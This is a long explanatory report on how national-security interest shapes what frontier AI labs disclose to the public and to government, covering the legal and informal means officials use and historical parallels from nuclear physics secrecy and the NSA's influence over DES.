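# How national security interest changes what private AI labs do and disclose

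## What governments want from AI labs, and the means they have

On 5 December 2026, two rival American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and had worked with officials since then, including "close consultation on what to disclose and when". They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

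Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, which are private companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few years ago, these companies decided for themselves what to publish about a new model and when to start selling it. Governments, especially the US government, now treat the strongest models as a matter of national security, partly because a model that is good at repairing software is also good at breaking into it. Officials have gained some say over what the labs release and what they tell people, but the extent of this influence is hard for outsiders to measure because most of the conversations are private. Nuclear physicists, cryptographers and telephone companies experienced similar government involvement in earlier decades, and those cases are better documented.

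### What labs disclose, and to whom

Frontier labs ordinarily tell the public about their work in several ways. Their researchers publish papers, and new models come with documentation, often called a "system card", that describes how the lab tested the model and which dangers it found. Most of the large labs also have a published policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's, the Preparedness Framework, ties stronger safeguards to thresholds in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. Labs also publish incident reports when something goes wrong. Releasing a model is probably the most informative disclosure, because outsiders can check the company's claims against the model.

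AI labs never disclosed everything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2024 that the leading labs had published nearly everything a couple of years earlier but had already stopped publishing their algorithmic advances. So a lab's silence about a method is not by itself a sign that anyone in government asked for it.

Disclosure to government, meaning whatever a lab tells officials or lets them test, can rise while public disclosure falls. Officials learned of the cryptographic weaknesses first, for example, and the public got a later, less detailed account. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a smaller example. The Commerce Department posted a page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntarily letting its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their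 models, then took the page down shortly afterwards. The removal reduced public disclosure, even though government testers had gained access to more labs' models.

Labs sometimes share more with trusted partners than with the public. Anthropic at first withheld its model Mythos from general release and gave it to a selected group of technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. These partners may still know less than the government, and companies outside the group may not know what information they lack.

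### What officials want

Governments most often want early access to models. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days with their frontier models before release. The order applies to "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Officials want to know what a model can do before an adversary can try it. They have also begun to want information about how the companies are run. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six firms signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. By December the signatories had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as *White House says AI labs will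 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January.

Officials also want to keep rivals, in practice mostly China, from getting the models, and to protect the models from theft. The first aim concerns whom a lab may serve or hire. The second is mainly a matter of stopping spies and hackers from copying a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 memo from Trump directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries and also called for deeper partnerships with AI companies.

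The partnerships suggest that the government also wants to use the models. According to the Cairo Review essay, it wants the best ones inside its own secure systems, on conditions it can shape. The essay also mentions reports from early June that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codemaking and codebreaking agency, was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. An agency doing this has a motive for secrecy that has little to do with public safety, because once a software flaw is widely known, its owner repairs it and the agency can no longer use it.

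Finally, governments want to control alarming news. The joint statement of 5 December followed a week in which conflicting warnings about encryption rattled markets, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described officials and labs coordinating to calm people down. This aim can lead to more disclosure as well as less, since reassuring people can require a public statement.

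These aims partly conflict. An agency that wants to use a model wants it finished and widely installed on government machines, but each installation gives thieves another target. A warning strong enough to make companies replace their encryption will also frighten investors. "The government" is several offices with different jobs, and in mid-2026 it was still unclear, in the Cairo Review's judgment, who had the authority to decide whether a model could be released.

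### The means, and their limits

No American statute gives officials a general power to order a private company to keep its research secret. Officials instead use narrower powers, most of which Congress wrote for other purposes, and informal requests.

Contracts are the mildest of these means because a company can refuse or negotiate them, and the restrictions they impose cover only the contracted work. A company that sells to the Pentagon or an intelligence agency accepts the agency's terms. Under standard defense terms, it may not release even unclassified information about the contracted work without approval. Employees on classified projects need security clearances and sign secrecy agreements that still apply after they leave the job.

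Export control reaches further, because it also applies to companies that have never done business with the government. The Commerce Department controls civilian technology with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the State Department controls weapons technology under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. A company may need a license before it gives controlled technology to a foreign person or country. Showing the technology to a foreign colleague in a San Francisco office can count as an export to that colleague's country, which matters a great deal to labs with many foreign researchers. The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without issuing a public rule. Commerce controls generally do not cover information that is already public, so officials have a reason to pay particular attention to the weeks before a paper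 is published.

Classification is among the weakest instruments the US government has over private research. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or otherwise controls, so they cannot use it to classify a discovery that a lab makes with its own staff and money. The exception is Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act's category for information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material, which is secret from its creation, whoever creates it. A lab that tests whether its model could help somebody design a nuclear weapon may encounter Restricted Data. The government can also classify the results of its own classified tests on a lab's model, and the lab may then be unable to tell the public how the model scored.

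Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office issues a secrecy order when a defense agency judges that publishing a patent application would harm national security. The order withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. It lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. An inventor who discloses it can forfeit the patent and risks up to two years in prison, while one who complies can claim compensation. These orders apply only to patent applications, so they don't cover a training method that a lab keeps as a trade secret.

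The Defense Production Act of 1950, written with industrial production in mind, lets the president put government orders ahead of a firm's other customers and demand information about industrial capacity. President Biden extended the second power to AI in 2023, when he required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters with the government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the act in the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic early in 2026. It is unsettled whether the act could force a company to change a product, for instance by removing a restriction on how customers may use it. Congress has to renew the act's main powers periodically.

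Under statutes covering defense and civilian purchasing, officials can designate a supplier a supply-chain risk if they find that it endangers government systems, and exclude it from some or all government work. The defense version applies to procurement for national security systems and requires officials to find in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available. A designated company loses government business and may also lose business from other contractors that no longer want it in their products. The designation doesn't let officials edit a company's papers or delay a release. According to *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, the label was for foreign adversaries such as Huawei until Hegseth applied it to Anthropic in February 2026.

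The government can use gag orders to keep its own requests secret. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records from a communications company and, if it certifies that disclosure would do harm, forbid the company to mention the letter. Orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually carry a similar prohibition. The recipient can challenge the gag before a judge. Because these gag orders accompany demands for information about somebody, officials could use them to conceal what a chatbot company hands over about its users, but not to suppress a research finding.

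The remaining means is informal pressure, in which an official makes a request that is not legally binding but holds powers the company would rather not see used. No statute creates this pressure, and the main limit on it is the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade a private party, but they may not threaten it in order to suppress speech, as the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* in 2024. Companies are probably reluctant to rely on that ruling, because they would have to sue the people who license their exports and buy their products.

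In the June order, Trump asked for early access but did not require it, and the order rejects licensing. Yet within weeks the Cairo Review reported that several AI executives had come to believe officials expected both early access and continuous consultation around major launches. In October, when the administration had still not published the framework behind the arrangement, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would now make approval mandatory before release, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the bill as in effect formalizing what the administration already does.

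### Three routes from attention to conduct

National security attention can change a company's conduct in at least three ways, and who is responsible depends on which one applies. The fact that officials have these powers is not enough to explain why a lab took a particular action.

One means governments have is compulsion. An official orders a lab to do something, or asks in a way that the lab's managers take as a threat, and they comply. Compulsion leaves the best evidence, such as orders, court filings and leaked letters, although evidence of secret orders may take decades to surface.

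Another is anticipatory compliance, in which companies act without being asked. Managers consider what officials might do next and act first, either to avoid a rule or to help write it. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, offered a fairly pure example in June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Karp had been telling other technology executives for six months that the government was going to nationalize them. He urged them to be more disciplined, and in particular to stop boasting that AI had let them fire most of their staff. He was advising companies to change what they tell the public because of what the state might do.

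The remaining means is shared interest. A lab loses as much as the government does if a foreign spy copies its best model. Labs also need the government's help with chips, electricity, permits and access to foreign markets, and some of their leaders sincerely share officials' strategic views. According to a critical reading in the Cairo Review, Anthropic's public case combines the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that American labs should keep a decisive lead over China. A company that believes both will do many things that security officials would otherwise have to ask for.

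The same act can fit all of these explanations. When Anthropic held Mythos back, it said the model could be dangerous in the wrong hands and offered to work with the government on defending against such models. That looks like shared interest, but a company trying to get ahead of restrictions it expected would have behaved in much the same way. Timing helps a little to distinguish the cases, since a change that came before any request cannot be a response to one. Commercial motives are less likely if a lab gave up revenue that its less exposed competitors kept collecting. Managers' private statements from the time would be the best evidence, but they are usually the last to become public.

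### Three forecasts

Before most of this happened, people who follow AI predicted how governments would behave. Three of their predictions differ enough that we can use the record to judge between them.

Aschenbrenner expected a government-led project. He argued that the labs treated security as an afterthought and were handing the key secrets of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) to the Chinese Communist Party. China could steal both the model weights and the algorithmic secrets, and he thought the secrets alone could be worth as much to it as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He thought competition would stop the labs from fixing this themselves, because a lab that accepted a 10% slowdown for the sake of security would fall behind its rivals, even though the country would be better off if every lab accepted it.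 He also argued that private effort would not be enough, citing a security expert's estimate that even after a crash program by the companies, China could probably still take the weights if that became its top priority. In his view, only the state can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the NSA's experience. He therefore expected officials to eventually find the situation unbearable and clamp down. He imagined data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, researchers working in rooms built for classified material, constant monitoring of staff, and less freedom for them to leave. He expected the Pentagon and Congress to be discussing an AGI Manhattan Project by 2026 or 2027. If he was right, public disclosure about frontier research should more or less end.

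In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) argue that this picture is too simple. They accept its premises that private American labs lead, that the technology matters for national power, and that the US government will not tolerate losing its superiority, but they expect the government to increase its control in stages rather than take the labs over. Frontier AI has more than a trillion dollars of private funding, tens of thousands of participants, and owners that include some of the world's largest corporations, so a takeover would be legally and financially difficult and might destroy the lead it was meant to protect. They also think it would be unnecessary, because the government could get what it wants by using one policy lever after another as its worries grow. They list thirteen sets of levers. Oversight, for example, ranges from monitoring key data to placing permanent government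 liaisons inside the labs, while research controls include classification, export limits and compulsory sharing of findings with a federal agency. Total nationalization would be a last resort. A reader objected that a government truly frightened of superintelligence would disregard the legal and economic obstacles. They replied that ownership is not the same as control, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, over matters like cybersecurity, weapons and what reaches China. If they are right, disclosure should change piecemeal, and each change should be traceable to a particular lever and usually to a particular scare.

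The last forecast is slightly older and much less developed. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, people on an online forum argued about whether the government might have been involved. One commenter made a broader conjecture. The US government had seen AI as a security issue since long before ChatGPT, the commenter argued, but it would naturally prefer to work behind the scenes with American companies, and if officials decided that a company needed closer oversight, they would want the resulting changes to look like ordinary corporate decisions. Others in the discussion replied that American agencies are not nearly organized enough to do this, and that mistakes by inexperienced directors were enough to explain the OpenAI crisis. A reader of Cheng and Katzke's essay later wondered whether informal, unannounced means could give the government as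 much control over a lab's decisions as nationalization would. The 2023 conjecture is hard to test because it predicts that there will be no visible pressure. It does imply, though, that opened files, legal discovery or leaks should show that officials were behind changes that companies had presented as their own.

Outright nationalization, which Cheng and Katzke had thought remote, became an ordinary subject of American politics in 2026, though largely because of concerns about money and jobs. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, which would give a public fund votes and board seats. Days later Trump said the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman had been pitching a government stake to officials for months, according to Lichtenberg. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser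 on AI, responded that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that was already under way. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saw the debate as the latest round of an argument that recurs with every powerful technology. From the left, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. The Cairo Review thought formal nationalization was not close and expected labs to end up like defense contractors, privately owned but subject to reporting rules, clearances and government priority in a crisis. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposed turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them,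 with Congress overseeing research as it does at the national laboratories and the data centers run like water or power utilities. Schneier and Sanders expect publicly owned models to be open and transparent, whereas Aschenbrenner's government project would put the same research behind armed guards. Nationalization could therefore either increase or reduce what the public gets to see, depending on the form it takes.

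## Nuclear research: voluntary silence, then secrecy by law

Aschenbrenner's guarded AI project resembles the Manhattan Project, and he retells the story of the physicist Leo Szilard as a lesson for today's labs. Secrecy in nuclear physics began before the Manhattan Project. In 1939 Szilard, who had no job and no government backing, tried and failed to persuade physicists in several countries to stop publishing their results on uranium. By the end of 1940 American physicists were withholding nearly all their work on the subject, although they were not legally required to. Congress made the secrecy compulsory in 1946.

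### Szilard's appeal

In January 1939 physicists outside Germany learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus and release energy, a process they called fission. They did not yet know whether the split also frees new neutrons. If it frees enough, some will split other nuclei, which free more neutrons. Such a chain reaction could drive a power station or perhaps a bomb.

Szilard had worried about this for years. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), he thought of the chain reaction in 1933, patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Senior British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also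 suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

When Szilard raised secrecy again in New York in 1939, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they had both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard made a tentative first appeal to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. He wrote that some physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such work out of the journals, but had not decided, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on uranium but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in mid-March the French team reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

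The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When the French paper reached New York, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also expected Joliot to agree eventually to withhold results, since the Americans could read Joliot's work without sharing their own.

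On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Until then, physicists would share their manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Szilard's circle also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

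Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, was visiting the United States. He thought a devastating explosion unlikely and doubted that physicists could keep really important results from military experts when so much was already public. His doubt about secrecy had some basis, since Badash, Hodes and Tiddens concluded from the press coverage, in *Nuclear Fission* (1986), that the prospect of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939. Bohr nevertheless agreed to help and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to consult him before publishing anything.

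### How one laboratory broke the pact

The French team replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but too late. They had learned that an American news agency, Science Service, had already reported the Washington group's work in February. According to Weart, this was a misunderstanding. The Washington group had seen a few stray neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction, and a later Science Service release had wrongly presented the French discovery as confirming that result. Szilard explained the difference and asked again, but Joliot replied that he thought they should publish now.

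In the US government's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth gives a slightly different reason. He attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*, submitted before all the Americans had joined. The Washington group had also published in that journal, so Smyth was probably describing the same incident.

The team had other reasons besides the news report. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle. He and his colleagues also feared that if a rival published first, they would have trouble raising money for nuclear power, which they expected much sooner than a bomb. They doubted that papers shared privately among four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. And as far as they knew, the plan came only from two Central European refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. Weart thinks they might have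 taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.

In a letter to Szilard later that April, Joliot accepted the principle of an agreement, but he thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory capable of the research. One publication is enough to inform the whole world, including Germany, and the laboratories that kept quiet then lose credit for their discoveries without keeping them secret. Each laboratory therefore has a reason to publish as soon as it expects another to do so, even if all of them would prefer general silence. In this case both teams wrongly expected others to publish, because they believed that physicists everywhere were racing to detect the neutrons, when only Paris and Columbia were doing that kind of experiment.

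Columbia gave up within days and asked the *Physical Review* to print its papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which then began official research.

### Why the silence held after 1940

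When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the neutral United States kept publishing, but Szilard held back his own paper about reactors. In a letter to the editor of the *Physical Review*, Szilard (1940) explained that the government had shown some interest in the matter for national defense and that somebody should inquire in Washington before publication.

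The government was not much help. President Roosevelt had appointed a small committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, but it was almost inactive. Szilard suggested to Briggs that young physicists should get extra pay for giving up publications, because they had not yet made their names and had the most to lose. At a meeting in late April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists might censor themselves as much as they felt necessary.

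The physicists nearly acted too late. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that would itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it. Szilard replied that one of his own papers was secret, hinting at an official policy that did not exist, and Turner agreed to delay publication. Then on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of Turner's process but had not connected their work on new elements with fission. Its publication drew protests from as far away as Britain.

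By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was setting up a system that could catch such papers. He proposed it at a National Research Council meeting, which Smyth dates to April 1940 and Weart to about the beginning of June. Breit became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium and wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. If an editor had doubts about a paper, he would send it to Breit, who mailed it to the subcommittee's members and told the editor their decision. A limited group of researchers could still read the papers the subcommittee held back. Breit also promised to publish them eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit.

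In the American Institute of Physics' *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit recalled that the arrangement was informal. He described the subcommittee's field as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. No one had officially cleared the physicists he consulted. He left Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against Szilard, and he had a good deal of trouble over Hans Bethe, whom somebody in a high position thought unreliable.

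The procedure was almost entirely the work of physicists. Weart says the government did not participate, but Smyth lists Briggs, a government official, among the subcommittee's members. No law required anybody to take part. Even so, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*, 237 journals were cooperating within a year, across every field of defense-related research.

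Several things had changed since Joliot's refusal. Germany was overrunning France, and Halban and Kowarski, Joliot's two main collaborators, escaped to England, where physicists were already keeping quiet. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit's scheme also depended less on trust than Szilard's, which had needed a promise from every laboratory. It relied on the cooperation of editors, so an American physicist who wanted to publish anyway would have had trouble finding a journal. Breit's promise of dated publication eased some of the worry about credit.

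Then the government became the physicists' employer. Columbia's first large contract for uranium research, worth $40,000, took effect in November 1940, and many more followed. Smyth reports that war work soon absorbed most American physicists and that the committee eventually received almost no papers. The voluntary system therefore held back papers mainly over a fairly short period. This makes it weaker evidence that researchers will stay silent for years while they are free to publish and have rivals who do.

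### What the withheld measurements did to Germany

The result most often credited with affecting the war was a measurement on graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, which slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more readily. The moderator must also absorb very few neutrons. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbs hardly any. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia work, eventually asked Fermi to withhold it.

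In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the same quantity and got a value more than twice Fermi's, probably because his graphite contained impurities such as boron, which absorbs neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, a rare form of water that it never got enough of. Halban and Kowarski made a similar error in England, but researchers there could check it against Fermi's figure. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

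Other historians give the number less weight. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known theorist, was considering both graphite and heavy water in 1939. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, has argued that the physicist Wilhelm Hanle traced the problem to impurities, and that army officials knew purer graphite would work but judged heavy water cheaper. If Walker is right, Fermi's paper would have told the Germans little they did not find out themselves.

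A working reactor would also have been a long way from a bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway said that when the armaments minister asked Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. The secrecy may well have delayed a German reactor, but the claim that it kept Germany from building a bomb is much harder to defend.

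### What Flerov inferred from the silence

Georgy Flerov was a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own. While in the army, he looked for new work on nuclear physics in American journals and found none. The physicists had hidden their results, but a reader who knew the field could see that they had all stopped publishing at once. Flerov correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start one too.

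The letter probably did not start the Soviet bomb program. A 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books judged it unclear whether the letter alone would have made any difference. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Дьяков and Гуревич, 2013), a history of the Leningrad institute where Flerov worked, reports that the fate of the original letters is still uncertain, although one reached the official responsible for wartime science. By October 1941, spies had supplied Soviet intelligence with something far more useful, a British government committee's report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Stalin ordered a study of the question in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work.

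At least one Soviet insider did think the silence mattered. Ptak quotes a remark by Igor Golovin, an assistant to the Soviet project's scientific head, that the lack of any American response to the discovery Flerov shared helped convince Moscow. The National Academy of Sciences also announced the American censorship publicly, and TIME reported that the *Physical Review* was coming out once a month instead of twice for lack of new, nonsecret research.

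To avoid giving such a signal, the physicists would have had to keep publishing a plausible stream of harmless papers. They also could not withdraw what was already in print. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published a method for calculating how much material a chain reaction needs, and later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. According to Holloway, the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used the method to estimate that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of uranium.

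### Restricted Data

Congress replaced the wartime arrangements with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material and created the legal category of Restricted Data. This category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission decided was safe to publish. Anyone who passed the data on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

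The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to build and run reactors under license, and allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to give their employees access to secret data once it had cleared them. Congress kept the category of secret data largely intact. Today it covers data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of "special nuclear material" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Officials have since declassified most of the data that civilian reactors require.

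Restricted Data is secret without an official declaring it so, unlike ordinary classified information, and its definition does not depend on who produced the data or who paid. The government therefore reads the law as covering a physicist who works out a weapon design at home with her own money, even if she has never held a clearance or seen a secret document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". She commits a crime if she shares it with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop her before she does.

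Officials can act only on private work they know about, and they have rarely tested this power. They used it openly on SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that fissions most readily, and both power stations and bombs generally need a higher share. SILEX uses a laser tuned to excite the molecules containing uranium-235 and leave the others mostly alone, so that the two can be separated. The Australian company Silex Systems developed the process in the 1990s and licensed it in 1996 to USEC, an American enrichment company.

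In June 2001 the US Department of Energy announced that certain privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data. This appears to be the only time the department has publicly classified private work in this way. The funding was not entirely private, since USEC had been a government corporation until 1998. American law alone could not require a company in Sydney to keep the information secret, but the United States and Australia had signed an agreement in 1999 under which Australia would protect the technology.

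Silex Systems does not seem to have resisted the secrecy, and it had little reason to. It wanted American partners and an American license to build a plant, and secrecy kept the process from competitors as well as foreign governments. The company still sells shares to the public. It tells shareholders about contracts and test milestones, but not how the essential parts of the process work.

Secrecy affected outside experts more than shareholders, because critics without clearances had to argue about the technology's danger without seeing the details on which it depends. Many experts worried that a compact laser plant would be easy to hide and could help a country make bomb material. In 2010 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for physicists in the United States, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to require an assessment of that risk before licensing such plants.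 The commission licensed a SILEX plant in 2012 and later refused the petition.

### United States v. Progressive

The government met much more resistance in 1979, when it tried to stop a magazine article. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons. He had no clearance or access to classified papers, but he worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to print his article and sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy.

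Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors declined, and in March the government sued. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication and then an injunction. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren said that case was different because the Papers were historical and no statute had authorized an injunction. He accepted that Morland had not written a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. Bethe gave a statement supporting the government.

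The lawsuit revealed information because, to win, officials had to swear that the reconstruction by Morland, a reporter, contained real secrets. Foreign weapons designers could infer from this that it was worth reading. Much of the argument took place in secret filings, which defense lawyers with clearances could not discuss with their clients.

The information then began to turn up elsewhere. A researcher working with the defense found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials said it had been placed by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described much of the same design in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Press Connection*, a paper in Madison, printed it on 16 September. The next day the government announced that it was dropping the case, because an injunction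 against one magazine could no longer keep the information secret. Dropping the case also let the government avoid a ruling from an appeals court that had just heard arguments and might have found that the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue, and no higher court has since settled the First Amendment question.

In 1979 Hansen made public what others wanted kept secret, roughly as Joliot had in 1939. The government had a statute and an injunction, but it could not keep the information secret once one person not covered by the injunction published it. SILEX stayed secret largely because the few people who understood the process also profited from keeping it secret.

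### What carries over to AI, and what does not

AI labs face much the same problem as Joliot. A lab that withholds a discovery for security reasons loses credit, and perhaps customers, if a rival publishes it, and the lab's managers may overestimate how close that rival is. Some of Breit's remedies might work for AI labs too, particularly dated proof of who was first and access for trusted colleagues. Journal editors would be less useful now because AI researchers can post papers online without a journal, so the decision to withhold a paper rests mainly with their employer.

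In early 1939 two teams were doing the decisive experiment, and Breit could consult most of the relevant American experts by mail. Frontier AI has far more researchers, and they work in countries whose governments regard one another as rivals. But only a handful of companies can afford to train the largest models, so an agreement about those models would need fewer parties than an agreement about research ideas.

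Nuclear weapons also had one customer, the US government, which paid for the research after 1940 and owned the nuclear material from 1946. Physicists who kept quiet gave up publications but lost no sales. AI labs sell to the public and need investors, who want to know what the models can do. Congress has not passed an equivalent of the Restricted Data rules for AI, and such a law would be difficult to write because a model's useful and dangerous abilities are often the same.

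Physical materials may be the most important difference. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and, by 1945, a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but it did not know where it would get enough uranium. It first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after receiving the description. Holloway said that by 1951 the Soviet program involved more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mainly mining uranium in East Germany. Training a frontier model also requires advanced chips, which are scarce and whose sale governments can restrict. But someone who steals a trained model's weights has the finished product, and needs far fewer chips to run it than the lab needed to train it.

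## Cryptography: IBM, university researchers and the NSA, 1973 to 2013

The US government had no scarce material like uranium to control in cryptography. A mathematician with a new idea for making or breaking codes needed little more than paper and some computer time. This hardly troubled officials while almost everyone doing serious work on codes worked for a government. In the 1970s, however, banks and computer companies began to need encryption, and private researchers independently reached results that the NSA considered secret. The agency got IBM to keep quiet for nearly two decades but had much less success with universities.

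### What IBM knew about its own cipher

In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM how to protect its cash dispensers. A thief who tapped the line could record the message that tells a machine to pay out, then send it repeatedly. IBM already had a cipher called Lucifer, designed by its researcher Horst Feistel, and it formed a group under Walter Tuchman to develop the idea. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards invited companies to propose a standard cipher for the government's unclassified data. The first proposals were disappointing, and the NSA had started work on a cipher of its own when one of its senior officials heard about Tuchman's project. According to the NSA's declassified history of the period, the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked on the design with him. The cipher became the official Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The government published the whole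 algorithm, but IBM did not explain the reasons for its design.

In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, explained why IBM had kept the reasoning behind the design secret. He wrote that by 1974 the team knew of a powerful unpublished attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They had built DES to resist it, so explaining the design would have revealed the attack. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept quiet because the attack worked against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if it were published.

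DES encrypts text in 64-bit blocks over sixteen rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. Each round combines half of the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight small lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Someone who knows the original message but not the key soon loses track of the intermediate values, because unknown key bits enter at every table.

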